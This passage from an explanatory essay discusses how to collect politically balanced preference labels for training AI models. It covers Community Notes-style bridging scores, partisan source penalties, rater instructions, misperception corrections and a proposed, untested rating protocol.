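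For the balanced answer, a note term of 0.20 and a viewpoint of 0 reproduce both sides' ratings. For the liberal argument, the note term has to be 0 and the viewpoint −0.40. Liberals then give it 0.50 + 0 + (−1 × −0.40) = 0.90, and conservatives give it 0.50 + 0 + (1 × −0.40) = 0.10.

| Rule | Balanced answer | Liberal argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lower of the two sides' scores | 0.70 | 0.10 |
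| Mean of a jury with six from each side | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Note term | 0.20 | 0.00 |

All the rules except the pooled mean rank the balanced answer higher. But in this simplified version, the note term mainly corrects for the imbalance in the pool and does not reward agreement as such. If a third answer scored 1.00 with liberals and 0.40 with conservatives, its note term would also be 0.20, tying it with the balanced answer even though conservatives like it much less. A jury with six people from each side would also score the two answers equally, and the pooled mean would put the third answer ahead, at 0.85. Only the lower-score rule would still rank the balanced answer higher. Community Notes partly solves this with a high cut-off. Ratings can't exceed 1, so if an answer needs an average of 0.90 across the two sides, neither side's score can be below 0.80.

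The example also fixed the viewpoints in advance, whereas the real system has to estimate them. The formula alone doesn't determine where the neutral point lies, because adding a constant c to every user's viewpoint and subtracting c × f_n from every note term leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged. The system chooses a neutral point by penalizing large values. The penalty is heavier on the note and rater terms than on the viewpoints, so the system explains ratings by political agreement where it can. In a very lopsided pool, the estimated neutral point could still be closer to the majority.

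The same idea could work for preference labels. If each response has a quality term and a viewpoint, the chance that rater u prefers A to B becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((i_A − i_B) + f_u × (f_A − f_B))

The general mean and the rater term drop out because they are the same for both responses. A developer could then train the language model on the quality terms alone. Each rater would have to judge enough political comparisons for the system to estimate their viewpoint, and the main division it found might not be political. If raters disagreed most about whether answers should be long or short, the method would favour answers of medium length. A single viewpoint scale would also work poorly for issues such as labour unions and the death penalty, which don't fit the left-right pattern well.

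This method also removes only part of a source penalty. If conservatives lowered their rating of the balanced answer from 0.70 to 0.50 because they suspected a liberal author, the answer's note term would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. The viewpoint term would absorb half of the penalty, and the other half would make the answer look worse to everyone.

### How well it works in practice

Fairly good evidence from fact-checking suggests that a well-chosen rule can get useful results from partisan raters. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) examined 205 notes about covid vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that adding a note to a misleading post reduced later reposts by 46%. Politically motivated volunteers have also been found to be at least as good as others at telling false posts from true ones.

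The main weakness is coverage, because X never publishes roughly nine out of ten proposed notes, often because too few people rate them or because raters with different viewpoints disagree. A fact-checking system can publish nothing in such cases, but an AI model usually has to give some answer about abortion, so its developer also needs scores for divisive responses. Success at judging accuracy is also a poor guide to success on moral questions. Raters with opposing politics can agree on a note because it is true, but there may be no similar fact to lead them to agree on whether the death penalty is just.

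No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on the same political comparisons using a majority vote, separate scores and a Community Notes rule in turn, and then asked both sides to judge the results. Researchers could cheaply begin by using PARETO to check which responses each rule would select.

### When the graders are AI models

Some companies use AI models instead of recruiting people for these tests. Anthropic's 2025 test of political even-handedness gave models matching requests from the left and the right, and AI models graded the answers. AI graders cost little and can apply the same definition of fairness to thousands of answers.

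But the grader learned what counts as fair partly from earlier raters and from the people who wrote its instructions. If those people leaned to one side, the grader may lean the same way on every answer, with no other raters to disagree. A developer can detect this only by comparing the grader's scores with the judgments of people from both sides, so it still has to recruit from both sides, though it needs fewer people.

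## Would different instructions correct the picture?

Even in a perfectly balanced pool, the same raters may give different labels when asked which response is better, which is fairer, or which both sides would accept. Only the last question requires them to guess what others think. Rewriting a question costs less than recruiting new raters, but there is little direct evidence about how it changes preference labels. Most of the available evidence comes from ratings of single AI answers and from experiments on political opinion.

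### Approval and fairness

Five of the seven statements in the survey by Stray and colleagues were about the answer: whether participants approved of it, and whether it was fair, included their view, was biased against their view, and summarized the issue well. The other two were about trusting the AI and using it again.

Participants' ratings of the balanced answer and of an argument for their own side differed much less on fairness than on approval. On average, their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer, while their agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most about 2% lower.

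The word "fair" does not seem to have made participants impartial. An impartial reader should find a balanced answer fairer than a one-sided argument stated as fact, so the fairness score should have risen, but it stayed level or fell slightly. Participants apparently considered an argument for their own side about as fair as an answer that gave both sides equal space.

The wording of the instructions could still change the training data. Conservatives who narrowly prefer the conservative argument to the balanced answer might split more evenly if asked which is fairer, and that would shrink the partisan gap. This is only a prediction, because nobody in the study chose between two responses.

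The design also limits what the comparison can show about wording, because every participant saw all seven statements about an answer on the same screen, and their response to one may have influenced the next. Responses to the seven statements correlated positively, and the researchers think they reflect a single underlying attitude. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to randomly assign raters to different questions.

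### Hiding the source or warning about it

Hiding the source is the simplest protection against a source penalty, and experiments on party cues, which tell people which party supports a policy, suggest how much it could matter. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, asked 798 Americans about eight policies, ranging from familiar ones, such as a higher minimum wage, to obscure ones, such as more money for oceanography. When participants read that Republicans in Congress supported a policy and Democrats opposed it, Republicans' support rose by about 30 percentage points and Democrats' fell by about 20.

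Ferrari also had some participants first read a warning that each party sometimes supports policies that many of its own voters would reject if they thought carefully. The warning reduced the effect of the Republican cue by 13.8 points among Republicans and by 6 points among Democrats, though the reduction among Democrats was not quite significant (p = 0.085). When the parties' positions were reversed, so that Democrats supported the policy, the warning had no detectable effect on either group.

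A warning is therefore a weak substitute for removing the cue. It might help raters who guess a source from the text, but Ferrari's participants read the parties' actual positions. It could also backfire by making raters look for political clues. The proposed experiment with randomly labelled responses could test this by giving the warning to some raters.

Telling raters to be objective looks even less promising. In an earlier experiment described by Ferrari, Taber and Lodge told participants to set their feelings aside and judge political arguments evenhandedly. Participants still rated arguments they already agreed with as stronger.

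### More effort or more information

Asking raters to think harder may not make them rely less on party loyalty. Ferrari asked every participant to think carefully, and party cues still had large effects. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) report two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues but effortful thinking did not.

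One reason may be that thinking harder about a tax doesn't help much if people don't know whom it affects. In an experiment described in a blog post from LSE (2019), Democrats were willing to follow their party to either side of a choice between sales and income taxes until the researchers explained that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of poorer people's income.

The explanation might instead have worked because Democrats could infer from the word "regressive" which position Democrats are supposed to hold. The NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research, raises this possibility in its summary *Policy over party* and adds that the effect of information varied by issue.

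For preference labelling, a developer could put a short explanation of the policy above the two responses. This would probably help most with unfamiliar subjects such as carbon taxes. It would probably help less with abortion, because raters already know what it is and a few facts are unlikely to settle a disagreement about its morality. An explanation that mentions only a policy's drawbacks could steer raters, so people from both sides should check it first.

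### Separating a rater's view from a guess

When raters are told to choose "the response both sides would find fair," each label mixes the rater's own judgment with a guess about other people. To separate the two, raters could first choose the response they prefer, then predict which one people on the other side would choose.

People can change their estimates of what others believe without changing their own positions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 American partisans how much they agreed with a position on an issue, and separately how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. Some conversations with a chatbot changed participants' estimates of the parties but not their own positions. A single question about what "everyone" would accept would have mixed the two.

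The developer should use the first answer for training and the second to look for misperceptions. Predictions shouldn't replace the other side's labels, since Democrats' guesses about what offends Republicans were hardly more accurate than Democrats' own labels.

Suppose a supporter of gun control prefers response B and predicts that only 3 of 20 opponents would choose it. If 11 do, the rater has badly misjudged them, but the training label still records the rater's honest preference.

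### Asking about many people, and paying for accuracy

Asking for a count, as in this example, may be better than asking what a "typical" opponent would choose. Graham and colleagues suspect that people imagine even typical members of their own group as more extreme than themselves, perhaps because they like to see themselves as different. Asking about 20 people also reduced the exaggeration in the token experiment by Dias and colleagues.

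But estimates given as counts can still be very wrong. In *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* (Petherick, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Brazilians estimated how many out of ten supporters of each main presidential candidate held certain views. Jair Bolsonaro's supporters guessed that 81% of supporters of his opponent, Lula, wanted to legalize abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, but the true figure was 46%. Lula's own supporters also guessed too high, at 60%.

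Paying for accuracy has had little effect on guesses about opponents, including in the token experiment. The size of the reward may be part of the problem. A standard way to reward honest predictions is:

bonus = b × [1 − (g − s)²]

Here b is the maximum bonus, g is the predicted share of people choosing a response, and s is the actual share. A rater earns the most, on average, by reporting the share they really expect, but the penalty for a large error is small. If b is $1 and 55% of opponents choose B, a rater who predicted 50% would earn almost the full dollar, and one whose badly wrong stereotype led them to predict 15% would still earn 84 cents.

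The developer also needs real labels from the other side to know s. Bonuses should apply only to predictions, because paying raters to match others' preferences would encourage them to hide their own.

### Correcting misperceptions directly

A developer could also try to correct raters' beliefs before they start work. Novak, Ramsey and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox*. Participants guess what the other side thinks and then learn the truth. The researchers' organization, Beyond Conflict, made a video of partisans discovering how wrong their guesses were. In an experiment with 2,270 people, watching the video reduced partisan animosity and dehumanization.

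Puryear and colleagues used an even simpler correction, telling participants that one political opponent condemned blatant moral wrongs. Neuroscience News' *Overestimation of Opponents’ Immorality Fuels Political Divide* reports that this made 202 students and community members less likely to dehumanize that opponent and slightly more interested in joining a cross-party organization. PsyPost's *People tend to exaggerate the immorality of their political opponents* reports that in another of the team's experiments, correcting beliefs about one opponent reduced dehumanization of the whole party.

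In Brazil, Petherick and colleagues asked participants to guess the level of support for a policy, then showed a randomly chosen group the real figures. Figures on abortion narrowed the gap between how much participants liked their own side and the other side by 6.7 points. Figures on Amazon deforestation narrowed it by 4.3 points, while figures on university quotas had no significant effect on liking.

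Two American teams used AI models as conversation partners. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 partisans. In one study, 500 people guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption. Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' support for it (d = 1.49), enough to mistake moderate supporters for opponents. Republicans' error about Democrats was much smaller (d = 0.24).

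Participants then spent ten minutes talking with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Their accuracy improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and Democrats improved more. This part of the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

The chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican chatbot was still closer to real Republicans than Democrats' initial guesses were, but the Democratic chatbot was further from real Democrats (d = 0.56) than Republicans' initial guesses were. Republicans nevertheless became slightly more accurate, but a chatbot like this could mislead raters who already understand the other side well.

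Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's stated party and whether it agreed with the participant. The perceived gap between the parties shrank most, by about a fifth, when the chatbot claimed to belong to the other party and agreed. But the researchers assigned this agreement at random, whether or not most members of that party really agreed, so the smaller perceived gap may not have been more accurate.

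| Correction | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real support for legal abortion (Petherick and colleagues) | Gap in liking between the two sides fell by 6.7 points | Not tested |
| Five minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by 9.8 points | 1.0 point after a week, not significant |
| Chat with an agreeing opponent (Kim and colleagues) | Gap in warmth towards the two parties fell by 5.3 points | No significant effect after at least four weeks |

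(The studies used different comparison groups and measures, so the sizes are not directly comparable.)

Some corrections last longer. Novak and colleagues report that the video reduced animosity for at least two weeks. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions* covers three experiments with 4,154 people. Learning that the other side dehumanized them less than they thought led participants to dehumanize the other side less, and the effect was still present a week later. But a rater who works on a project for months might need several reminders.

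### Would a correction improve the labels?

These experiments measured warmth, dehumanization, willingness to cooperate and beliefs about opponents, but none measured preference labels. A correction could make a liberal rater like conservatives more without changing which answer about gun control the rater prefers.

Kim's results suggest that this would often happen, since participants' own positions hardly changed. A correction seems more useful when raters predict the other side's reaction. Even then, more accurate beliefs about Republicans' shopping habits may not help raters predict which answer about school vouchers Republicans will prefer.

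The Brazilian results point to the opposite risk, that a correction will change raters' own views. Lula's supporters became less supportive of legal abortion after seeing figures showing that their own side supported it less than they had thought. Some may have changed their views to fit in. A developer who showed raters this accurate correction before collecting labels about abortion could change the preferences the labels are supposed to measure.

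Telling raters that "the two sides are closer than you think" could steer them too. They may take it as a hint that the developer wants moderate answers and choose accordingly. The partisan gap would shrink, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the message had removed an error.

The message would also mislead raters about issues such as abortion, where conservatives liked balanced answers much less than their own side's arguments. It would be better to show raters how people from both sides had judged sample responses, including some that divided them. The raters would then learn about the judgments they need to predict, without a general message about how divided the country is.

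A developer could check whether a correction steers raters by giving them pairs of arguments for the same side, one mild and one forceful. A rater's beliefs about opponents shouldn't much affect which of two liberal arguments they prefer. If liberals choose the milder argument more often because of the correction, the correction has probably changed their preferences or their idea of what the developer wants.

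### A proposed rating protocol

The following protocol is a proposal for contested moral and political questions, and it is untested as a whole.

1. **Record positions early.** Ask raters for their positions on the issues at least a few days before they start. Assign each comparison to equal numbers of supporters and opponents.
2. **Hide the source.** Remove the names of models and companies, and randomize which response comes first. If the policy is unfamiliar, add a short explanation that people from both sides have checked.
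3. **Ask for the rater's own judgment.** Use the question "Which response do you prefer?" and allow ties. Then ask how much the rater approves of each response, from 1 to 5, to record the strength of the preference.
4. **Ask about fairness separately.** Use "Which response is fairer?" as a second question and store the answers separately.
5. **Ask for predictions on a sample of comparisons.** After the rater has submitted their own answers, ask how many of 20 people on the other side would prefer each response. Don't use these predictions as training labels.
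6. **Pay for predictions only.** Pay the same amount for every carefully completed comparison, whichever response the rater prefers. Add a bonus for accurate predictions where the other side's real choices are available.
7. **Leave out general messages about polarization.** If the task depends on predictions, train raters with real judgments from both sides.

To test the protocol, a researcher could randomly assign raters to three groups, each with equal numbers from both sides of the issue. All three would judge the same 100 pairs of responses. The first group would choose "the response both sides would find fair". The second would follow the protocol. The third would follow it after reading that the two sides are closer than most people think.

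A separate panel, also balanced by position, would rate its approval of each response without seeing the source or any message about polarization. Each response's score would be its approval from the side that liked it less, and the target in each pair would be the response with the higher score. The researcher would exclude pairs whose scores were too close, then count how often each group's labels picked the target. The researcher would have to combine the labels in every group by the same rule, such as giving each side's choices equal weight, because otherwise the experiment would also be testing the effect of the rule.

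PARETO has only about 19 readings of each response, too few for this purpose. If 100 panel members from each side read each response, and the standard deviation were 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, each side's average would have a typical error of 0.03. The panel would need to provide 40,000 readings, about a third more than Stray's participants did.

If the first group picked the target in 60% of pairs and the second in 80%, the protocol would be clearly better at finding answers that both sides accept. But the first group might pick the target more often, since asking people for their own preferences can favour one-sided arguments. The developer could then check whether the second group's fairness answers did better. If the third group had a smaller partisan gap than the second but picked the target no more often, the message would have made the raters look more united without making their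 labels more useful.
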